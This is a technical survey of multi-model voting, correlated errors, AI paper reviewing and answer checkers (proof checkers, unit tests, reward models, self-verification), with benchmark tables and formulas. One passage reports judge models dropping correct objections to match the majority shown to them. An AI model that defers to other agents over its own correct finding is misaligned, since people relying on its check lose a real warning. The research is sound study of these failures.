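| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
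| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems. The gain on OlympiadBench is better evidence because that set is over twenty times larger, while the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. Liu found similar gains when DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the candidates instead, with 20 points on AIME 2024 and about 5 on OlympiadBench.

Some of the improvement may come from adding better models, whether or not they make different mistakes. To hold average accuracy equal, Liu took a vote among repeated answers from each of the four models, averaged the four results, and compared that average with votes of the same size across different models. Mixing the models added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The direct evidence that variety itself helps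 therefore rests heavily on the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

Taking more samples from one model did not make up for the missing variety on those problems. A vote over 32 answers from Qwen3-235B was right 43.3% of the time, while the four models, answering once each, reached 70.0%. However, agreement within one model was better than agreement between models for judging which answers to trust. On AIME 2024, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.10 to 0.13 higher.

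A panel can also do worse than its best member. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, the panel's choice passed the tests 90.9% of the time, while the best single model passed 93.3% of the time. On AIME 2024, removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's accuracy from 70% to 77%, but an operator without an answer key would not know which model to remove.

A cascade reduces the number of model calls. Liu asked two models first and called the other two only when the first pair disagreed. This took an average of 2.1 calls per question on GSM8K and 3.4 on GPQA, and matched the accuracy of the full panel on all five benchmarks Liu tried. The match is partly expected, because once two of the four votes agree, any other answer can at best tie.

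### The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer

Liu derived a formula for how often a whole panel gives the same wrong answer. Let $M$ be the number of models, $a$ their average accuracy and $\rho$ their error correlation. Let $s$ be the shared-error rate, which is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that other models also tend to give. Then

$$P(\text{same wrong answer from all}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

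The product is the chance that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that, if they are all wrong, they all give the shared wrong answer. The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that every model is more likely to fail on a hard one. A higher $\rho$ means that difficulty varies more.

For three models with an accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-error rate of 0.5, $k$ is about 2.33. The first model is wrong on 20% of questions. When it is wrong, the second is wrong 44% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is wrong 57% of the time. The product of these three fractions is 5.0%, the share of questions on which all three models are wrong. Multiplying by $0.5^3$ gives the share on which they all give the same wrong answer, about 0.6%.

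If the errors were independent, each fraction would stay at 0.20. All three models would be wrong on 0.8% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on 0.1%. A fourth model would cut the rate of shared wrong answers by nine-tenths. With a correlation of 0.3, a fourth model cuts that rate by only about two-thirds, from 0.6% to 0.2%.

The formula requires an answer key, because all three inputs depend on knowing which answers are wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred questions with known answers are enough. On MMLU-Pro, the version with a single shared wrong answer predicted a rate of 41%, but the measured rate was 14%. Liu's refined version allows several popular wrong answers, with shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and replaces $s^M$ with $\sum_j s_j^M$. Its predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average.

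The measured rates below come from the four models answering once each, with a rule that accepts only unanimous answers.

| Benchmark | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Same wrong answer from all four, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
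| GPQA Diamond | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

When coverage is low, a small value in the last column can still mean that a large share of the accepted answers are wrong. On GPQA, the four models were unanimous on only 13% of questions and shared a wrong answer on 3%, so nearly a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong.

Liu describes the rate as near zero on competition mathematics. That fits MATH-500 and the two AIME sets but not OlympiadBench, where the rate was higher than on GPQA. Every unanimous answer on AIME was correct, but there were only 16. If one in ten such answers were wrong, all 16 would still be right about 19% of the time. Models also share errors on competition problems. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* tested three models on 15 of them. Two of the 11 errors were the same wrong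 answer reached through the same invalid step, while eight were solutions cut short by a length limit.

Liu read all six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimous and apparently wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a form the grading software did not recognise, which leaves four shared errors in 198 questions, or 2%. In one of the four, every model gave an energy per mole when the answer key used energy per gram. In another, every model made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and counted 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

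The grading may have caused more trouble than that. Liu's panel was right on 37% of GPQA questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, voting over several of its own answers, was right on 63% of the 48 that Ding tried. If the software rejected many correct answers, it would often have rejected the same answer from all four models, making shared errors look more common than they were. The 14% for MMLU-Pro could be too high for the same reason, since Liu inspected only the GPQA cases. MMLU-Pro's ten answer options give wrong answers more room to differ than GPQA's four, which counts against Liu's explanation of the 14%, that having ten options forces wrong answers to coincide.

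### Accurate models make more similar mistakes

In Liu's figures, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different developers. Most of the reduction came from using more than one model, and using models from different developers added little.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made a far larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

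| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models matched each other more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the matching rate. For two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the study's fitted equation gives a matching rate of about 74%.

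Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Comparing the two models' answers would have revealed almost none of their errors on those questions.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two good models will often give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so these cases make up a larger share of the errors counted against them.

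Models also fail together because the same questions are hard for them. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analysed 27,842 questions using a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498 before adjusting for these estimates. After the adjustment, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, or practically none. The groups of models that failed together had almost no relation to who developed them.

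For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, an error shared by two models is equally harmful whether it comes from a hard question or from similar training. The cause matters more when choosing which models to compare. If shared errors come mostly from hard questions, replacing one capable model with another from a different company won't remove them. A smaller test of ten current models found some remaining dependence between models from different developers after adjusting for difficulty, but it was weak.

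### Eight models reviewing research papers

Ratings and written criticism are a harder test of independence because there is no single final answer to compare. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared the results with the recorded human reviews and decisions.

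Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. Eight models combined scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. The eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

A standard formula for averages shows how correlation can shrink a panel like this. If $n$ equally accurate ratings have errors with a correlation of $r$, their average is as precise as that of

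$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ratings. With $r = 0.1$, eight reviewers are worth 4.7 independent ones. With $r = 0.3$ they are worth 2.6, and no number of extra reviewers can raise the figure above $1/r$, or 3.3.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. But they used human opinion as their standard, which is not the same as a paper's true quality. *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (Newsroom America, 2026), a news account of the study, notes that the main measure of missed weaknesses gave no credit for problems only the models raised.

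Panels look better when the task is to find definite mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found only moderate overlap in the errors that different systems detected in astrophysics papers, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54.

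Pooling a panel's results is lenient because an error counts as caught if just one system flags it. Pooling also combines the systems' false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

### How a panel can help and still share its errors

The studies use different baselines. An error correlation of 0.47 is lower than the 0.68 that Liu found within one model, so a second model can be better value than another sample. But it is still far from zero, the correlation assumed in simple calculations that treat votes as independent. Wei and colleagues compared their panel with human reviewers, whose errors were less correlated than the models'.

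The chance that models share an error also depends on the kind of answer. Two models' wrong answers are less likely to match on AIME than on a multiple-choice test, where one wrong option may mislead both. Ratings can share a bias without matching exactly, for instance if every model rates the same paper too highly.

Better models can also make a panel more reliable even though checking for agreement catches a smaller share of their errors. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they give the same wrong answer in half of the cases where both are wrong. Requiring agreement then lets through a wrong answer on 9.8% of questions. If each model is instead right 90% of the time, with the same correlation, but three-quarters of their joint errors match, that figure falls to 4.1% because the models make fewer errors. However, the check misses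 41% of each model's errors, compared with about a third for the weaker pair.

### What happens when models read each other's answers

All of this assumes that the models answer separately. Many systems instead let them discuss the question so that a good argument can persuade the models that are wrong. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tested this by having seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct. The models first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with a short extract of the reasoning behind each, and then voted again.

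After one round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Among the judges that changed their verdicts, 96.3% moved towards the majority they had been shown. One of them had correctly found a bug but withdrew its objection, citing the majority's opinion.

Discussion mainly removed the disagreement that showed which verdicts were doubtful. In the blind vote, at least one panel member dissented in 16 of the 24 wrong decisions. By the third round, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous.

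A split vote had been only a weak sign of error, though. About 60% of the blind votes were split, and by Shu's counts the majority was wrong on 9% of those and 7% of the unanimous ones. A narrow split was a more useful warning. In the full set of 600 programs, the majority was wrong on 35% of 4–3 votes and on under 15% of the rest. Discussion also removed the narrow splits. Two remained after the first round and none after the second.

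Shu then changed what the judges saw before their second vote, using 280 programs for which every version of the test gave readable verdicts. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the shares of the increase that Shu reports.

| What each judge saw before its second vote | Unanimous second votes |
|---|---|
| Only a request to take another careful look | 84% |
| Invented verdicts, chosen at random | 78% |
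| The other judges' real verdicts | 90% |
| The real verdicts and some of the reasoning | 94% |

The judges' first votes had been unanimous on only 43% of these programs, so most of the convergence happened without any contact between the judges. Seeing the other judges' reasoning added just four points compared with seeing their verdicts alone. Even when the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of changed votes moved towards the majority shown. The safest vote to use as a check is the first one, taken before any discussion or second look.

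Only 291 of the experiment's 600 programs had readable verdicts in every round, and the contested programs, which matter most, were more likely to drop out. One judge caused most of the losses, but the same pattern appeared when Shu excluded that judge. The pattern also appeared in a smaller test on MATH-500, where one round of discussion raised the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from one to seven.

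Wei and colleagues also found that when models reviewing papers went through rebuttal and discussion, their ratings moved closer together but their shared errors remained. According to Newsroom America, when nine models acted as the final decision-maker using AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they used human reviews.

### Disagreement in a good panel

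A system that shows users a split vote may look broken, which makes discussion until everyone agrees tempting. But splits are normal even among accurate, independent advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how common they are. For a yes/no question, suppose $K$ independent advisers are each right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$. The chance of a visible split, with at least two advisers on each side, is

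$$P_{\text{split}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

The two subtracted terms cover the votes in which no more than one adviser stands apart from the rest. These are some results from the formula, with ties broken at random:

| Panel | Majority is right | Visible split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 advisers, each right 60% of the time | 68% | 73% |
| 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time | 94% | 95% |
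| 7 advisers, each right 80% of the time | 97% | 42% |
| 20 advisers, each right 90% of the time | over 99.999% | 61% |

In the last row, the majority is almost never wrong, but users would see a split on most questions. Adding advisers makes both a right majority and a visible split more likely. For large panels, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{pq})^K$ and the chance of no visible split like $p^K$. The two rates are equal when $4pq = p^2$, or $p = 0.8$. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel will split more often than its majority is right. The first two rows show the smallest panels for which this happens at those accuracies.

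The size of the majority still matters. If advisers are independent and each is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q$, the odds that the majority is right are $(p/q)^d$, where $d$ is its lead in votes. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, an 8–6 vote is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% across all votes. A 2–0 vote from two such advisers is as reliable as the 8–6 vote because the lead is the same.

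Real models are neither independent nor equally accurate, so the formula is more useful as a baseline than as a prediction. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated errors made splits rarer and unanimous mistakes more common. If a panel splits much less often than this baseline, its models may be making the same errors. Easy questions and unequal accuracies can also make splits rarer, so an operator has to allow for both before treating rare splits as a warning.

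## External checkers: programs, proof checkers and models that grade

Comparing answers cannot expose a mistake that all of them share. An external checker may catch it by testing the answer itself, for example by running a program on sample inputs or going through a proof line by line. Some checkers never pass a wrong answer, provided someone has correctly specified what counts as right, while others pass most of the wrong answers they are given.

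### What a pass guarantees

| Checker | What it examines | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Plan validator | Each action in a plan, in order | The plan reaches its goal under the stated rules |
| Constraint checker | The answer and a list of conditions | The answer meets every condition on the list |
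| Unit tests | A program's output on chosen inputs | The program is right on those inputs |
| Trained reward model | The text of an answer, or each step of it | The answer resembles answers labelled right in training |
| Another model, prompted to grade | The text of an answer | That model judged it right |
| The same model, prompted to grade itself | Its own answer | The model did not notice a mistake |

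Proof checkers, plan validators and constraint checkers are sound, meaning they never accept a wrong answer, as long as their own code has no bugs. They can also be very simple. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections. A sound checker may still reject a right answer, for example if it runs out of time on a long proof, and the model then needs extra attempts.

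Unit tests sample a program's behaviour, so a pass says nothing certain about other inputs. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 8, 5] and [2, 9]. This program passes both:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Given [−4, −2], it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Automatic checkers can also be too strict. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses.

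The last three checkers in the table are learned. They can grade an essay or an argument, which no program can test exactly, but they may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

### The chance that an accepted answer is right

Three numbers determine how far to trust a pass. Let $a$ be the solver's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accepted answers are either right, with probability $at$, or wrong, with probability $(1-a)f$, so

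$$\text{selective accuracy} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}$$

If a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, its selective accuracy (the share of accepted answers that are right) depends on how often the solver is right. With a solver that is right 60% of the time, the checker passes on average 57 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of every 100, so selective accuracy is 93%. With a solver that is right only 10% of the time, it passes 9.5 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and selective accuracy falls to 51%.

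The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, which is 9.5 for this checker. The stronger solver starts with odds of 3 to 2 and the weaker one with odds of 1 to 9. For the weaker solver to reach 93%, the checker would have to accept fewer than 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

Code checkers vary widely in strength. For its experiments on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) built artificial checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If 10% of a solver's programs are right and the checkers accept all of those, the share of accepted programs that are right would be about 13%, 18% and 31% respectively, so most would still be wrong even with the strictest checker.

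$f$ is hard to measure because the relevant rate is how often the checker fails on questions where the solver has already failed, and the two failures may be related. A checker tested on random or obvious mistakes will seem stricter than it is on the plausible mistakes a solver makes. A checker model that shares a misconception with the solver may accept nearly all the answers based on it.

### Trying again until something passes

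Because checking often takes little compute, a system can keep drawing samples until one passes. This works well with a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong answer, so the final answer is always right. If each attempt is right with probability $a$ and the checker accepts a right answer with probability $t$, the system needs $1/(at)$ attempts on average. A sound checker that rejects half of all right answers therefore doubles the average number of attempts compared with one that accepts them all.

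With an imperfect checker, more attempts make it more likely that something passes, but not that the accepted answer is right. Let $q = at + (1-a)f$ be the chance that one attempt passes. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt $k$ and is right is $(1-q)^{k-1}at$. Adding this up over all $k$ gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^{k-1}at = \frac{at}{q}$$

which is the same selective accuracy as for a single attempt. A solver that is right 10% of the time therefore cannot get past 51% with the checker above, however many attempts it makes. A better model that is right 60% of the time on its first try would beat it with no checker at all.

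On a mixed set of questions, selective accuracy actually falls as the system keeps trying. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, with the same checker:

| Attempts allowed per question | Right answers accepted, per 100 questions | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 84% |
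| 3 | 55.7 | 14.2 | 80% |
| 10 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 74% |
| No limit | 72.4 | 27.6 | 72% |

Answers to easy questions pass the checker early, so later attempts go mostly to hard questions, where an answer that passes is less likely to be right. Whether to keep trying depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer does as much harm as four right ones do good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. In this example, allowing one attempt per question gives a small net benefit, and allowing three gives a small net loss.

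Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that each have an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the checker, and the extended tests showed whether an accepted program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

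Weaker models' accepted programs failed the extended tests more often. For several of these models, even an unlimited number of attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computing time. With larger penalties for wrong programs, the best number was sometimes zero.

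Some of the accepted programs had the same kind of flaw as the `largest` function. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Programs that passed only the original tests were also less readable than fully correct ones, by measures such as whether they followed the requested naming style.

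The size of the effect depends heavily on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that a minority of tasks with poor tests caused most of it, so better tests would raise the limit. Some models, including the Code Llama family, also gained from many more attempts when wrong answers did little harm. People wrote the tests in this study, but in practice a model often has to write them. If the model's program doesn't handle negative numbers, its tests may not cover them either.

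### Scores from trained reward models

A reward model learns from solutions labelled right or wrong and scores new ones. A system can accept solutions above a threshold or choose the highest-scoring candidate. Some reward models score only finished answers, while process reward models score each step, so a search can drop a weak line of reasoning early.

*UniScale* (2026) compared one checker's scores with correctness on 105,840 answers and found an AUROC of 0.81, meaning a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about four times in five. But the answers came from only 210 questions, and some of the result may come from the checker distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

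Choosing the highest-scoring answer also becomes riskier as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a reward model gives a near-perfect score to 1% of wrong answers. The chance that at least one wrong candidate gets such a score is about 10% with 10 wrong candidates and 87% with 200. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a decline of this kind with two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. Search guided by a reward model did better than plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind as the number increased, which the paper attributes to reward models ranking candidates wrongly.

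### GPT-4 as its own checker

In 2023, many researchers expected that a model could find its own mistakes, since checking is usually easier than solving. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on puzzles for which exact checkers exist:

- **Game of 24:** combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
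- **Graph colouring:** colour a small network with a fixed number of colours.
- **Blocksworld:** list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of problem with misleading names for the actions and conditions.

GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, the next prompt included its criticism and all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Sometimes the checker reported only that the answer was wrong, and sometimes it also named the first error. In the simplest version, GPT-4 received only the original question each time, until the sound checker accepted an answer. Each figure is the percentage of the 100 problems that were solved.

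| Task | One answer | Vote over 15 answers | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, "wrong" only | Sound checker names first error | Sound checker, up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 6% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 14% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 42% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

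Self-checking lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, while a sound checker raised it on all four. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a checker that could identify the right one, and that the content of the feedback hardly mattered. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 improved by checking itself, and feedback naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 fresh attempts achieved.

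They also measured GPT-4's error rates as a checker on separate sets of 500 to 4,100 proposed solutions. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for an accepted answer to those rates and GPT-4's accuracy on a single answer.

| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with no check | Accuracy of accepted answers, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
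| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% | 5% | 29% |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% | 40% | 75% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% | 4% | 19% |

When GPT-4 checked graph colouring answers, it accepted wrong ones slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. It often cited connections that did not exist in the graph. On both graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected over 95% of right answers, and the system then moved on to worse attempts or ran out of rounds.

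On Game of 24, the system did worse than these rates would predict. GPT-4 should have solved about 4% of problems and accepted its answers in the first round, and later rounds should have added to that, but the final score was 3%. Perhaps its mistaken criticism misled later attempts, or it judged its own answers less accurately than those in the separate set. It sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 but still marked it wrong.

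### What more computation did for self-checking

Later work got much better results by spending far more on the check. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both to solve problems and to grade the solutions:

1. Draw 200 solutions to the problem.
2. Ask the model up to 50 times whether each solution is right. Each time, it first rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting steps and proofs, then looks for errors.
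3. Choose the solution with the highest average score. If the top three have nearly equal scores but different answers, compare them in pairs, asking the model to find where they diverge and which is right at that point.

| Test | Problems | One answer | Vote over 200 | Self-check over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
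| LiveBench reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

More computation alone does not explain the gains, since voting over 1,000 solutions instead of 200 made almost no difference. Self-checking could pick out a correct answer that hardly ever appeared. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The model gave the common answer an average score of 0.36 and the correct one 0.98.

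Unlike the reward models in *Scaling Flaws*, this checker became more accurate as the number of candidates grew. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly argued, which makes it easier to check. Repeated judgements may also have helped by averaging out occasional high scores for wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which covers long tasks such as operating robots, likewise reports that a prompted model's checks improve with repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria.

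Each of these results came from a single run, and the AIME set has only 15 problems. Self-checking needed the pairwise comparisons to beat voting on MATH. Without them, it solved 457 problems, three fewer than voting. On olympiad questions within LiveBench, self-checking did slightly worse than voting. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the full procedure cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates early would cut that to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker would cut it to about $12. With Flash as the checker, the system solved seven of the 15 AIME problems but did slightly worse than voting on MATH.

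Without such elaborate prompting, models of that period were poor checkers. Zhao and colleagues collected right and wrong solutions to problems that were difficult for their own system, and asked other models to grade them. GPT-4o accepted 77% of the right solutions but also 69% of the wrong ones. By the formula, checking with GPT-4o would raise a solver's accuracy from 60% to only 62%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, accepted all the right solutions and 31% of the wrong ones, which would raise the same solver's accuracy to 83%. Error rates on ordinary solutions should be lower, since these were hard cases.

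### Training a model to check itself

A model can also be trained specifically to check answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, rewarding one version for solving problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The training sets for judging contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict. All versions then graded solutions written by a different model.

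| Model size | Before this training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at checking. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. The figures also combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how often each model would accept a wrong answer.

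Training a model to check answers also improved its ability to solve problems. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to check was about as accurate on new problems as the one trained to solve (38.4% against 38.9%), and it used about a quarter as many tokens. Adding a model's own judgements to a majority vote helped less. With 32 samples, this raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. Before the training, adding the model's judgements made almost no difference on those tests and lowered accuracy on Minerva from 14.3% to 10.7%.

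*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), treats the early failures of self-checking as results about particular models, prompts and tasks, rather than as evidence that models in general cannot check themselves. The survey also notes that training on problems with checkable answers can build some checking and revision into a model's ordinary reasoning, but it considers whether this holds up on unfamiliar problems an open question. The models in all these experiments are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview suggests that the newer models are better checkers.

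A better checker may still miss its own misreadings of a problem. For example, a model that has misread the bakery problem can check every line of its solution carefully and find nothing wrong.

### Proving the wrong statement

Sound checkers have a related weakness. They test an answer against formal conditions that somebody has to translate from the original question. The translation gap is the difference between what the checker certifies and what the person wanted to know. A Game of 24 checker that only tested whether the expression equals 24 would accept 12 + 12 whatever the four given numbers were. A plan validator can certify a delivery route that crosses a closed bridge if the formal conditions omit the closure.

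A mismatch between a formal statement and the original sentence is easy to miss because the notation looks precise. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a formal statement about debts may not mean what the original sentence meant. The conditions in a formal statement may also contradict each other. Any claim about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5 is true because no such numbers exist, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof of it.

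Mistakes like these can make a statement easier to prove, so trying again favours the mistranslations. Suppose 5% of formal statements misstate the question, and a model can prove 90% of those but only 30% of the faithful ones. Out of 100 questions, it proves about 4.5 misstated statements and 28.5 faithful ones. Nearly 14% of the certified proofs are then for misstated questions, even though the checker has made no mistakes.

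If the same model writes both the answer and the formal conditions, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. In the bakery problem, the model could give the answer 9 and write a condition that the shelter receives a quarter of all 60 rolls. A sound checker would accept the answer because it satisfies that condition. Cai and colleagues point out that a symbolic checker can determine whether a proof meets its specification, but not whether the question has been interpreted as intended. They also recommend restating the problem when samples misread it in the same way.

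Proof checkers are most valuable when the statement is short and the proof is long. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The statement fits on one line, while the original proof runs to more than a hundred pages of difficult mathematics. Someone who could never follow the proof can still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, and the checker can verify the proof. If a statement relies on many specialised definitions, the reader has to check those too. A requirement such as "the software should be easy to use" may have no adequate formal version.

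### Checking programs by running them

Most programming tasks come with a description and a few example tests, not a formal specification. To get more tests, a system can have a model write a reference program that solves the task by a slow but simple method, such as trying every possibility. The reference program's outputs serve as the expected answers for new inputs. But if the reference program is wrong, it makes a correct solution look faulty, and the system may break that solution while trying to fix it.

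Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, reduced this risk by comparing several reference programs before trusting any of them:

1. Have the model write ten reference programs for the task.
2. Generate hundreds of random inputs that fit the task's description.
3. Run every program on every input and note whether its output matches the most common one.
4. Estimate each program's reliability from its whole pattern of matches.
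5. If the best program scores at least 0.95, use it to create tests. Otherwise, use only the example tests supplied with the task.

Step 4 does more than count votes. Suppose a coupon requires a purchase of at least $25 and at least three items. Of seven programs that check the coupon, three are right, two wrongly require more than $25, and two wrongly require more than three items. The right result wins by five votes to two on an order of five items for exactly $25 and on an order of three items for $40. On an order of three items for exactly $25, both kinds of wrong program reject the coupon, so the wrong result wins by four votes to three.

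Dong and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining the judgements of people whose reliability is unknown. It estimates how often each program errs and which side is probably right on each input, repeating both estimates until they stabilise. In the coupon example, it scores the three correct programs clearly higher than the rest, whereas their average agreement is only slightly higher, at 13/21 against 11/21.

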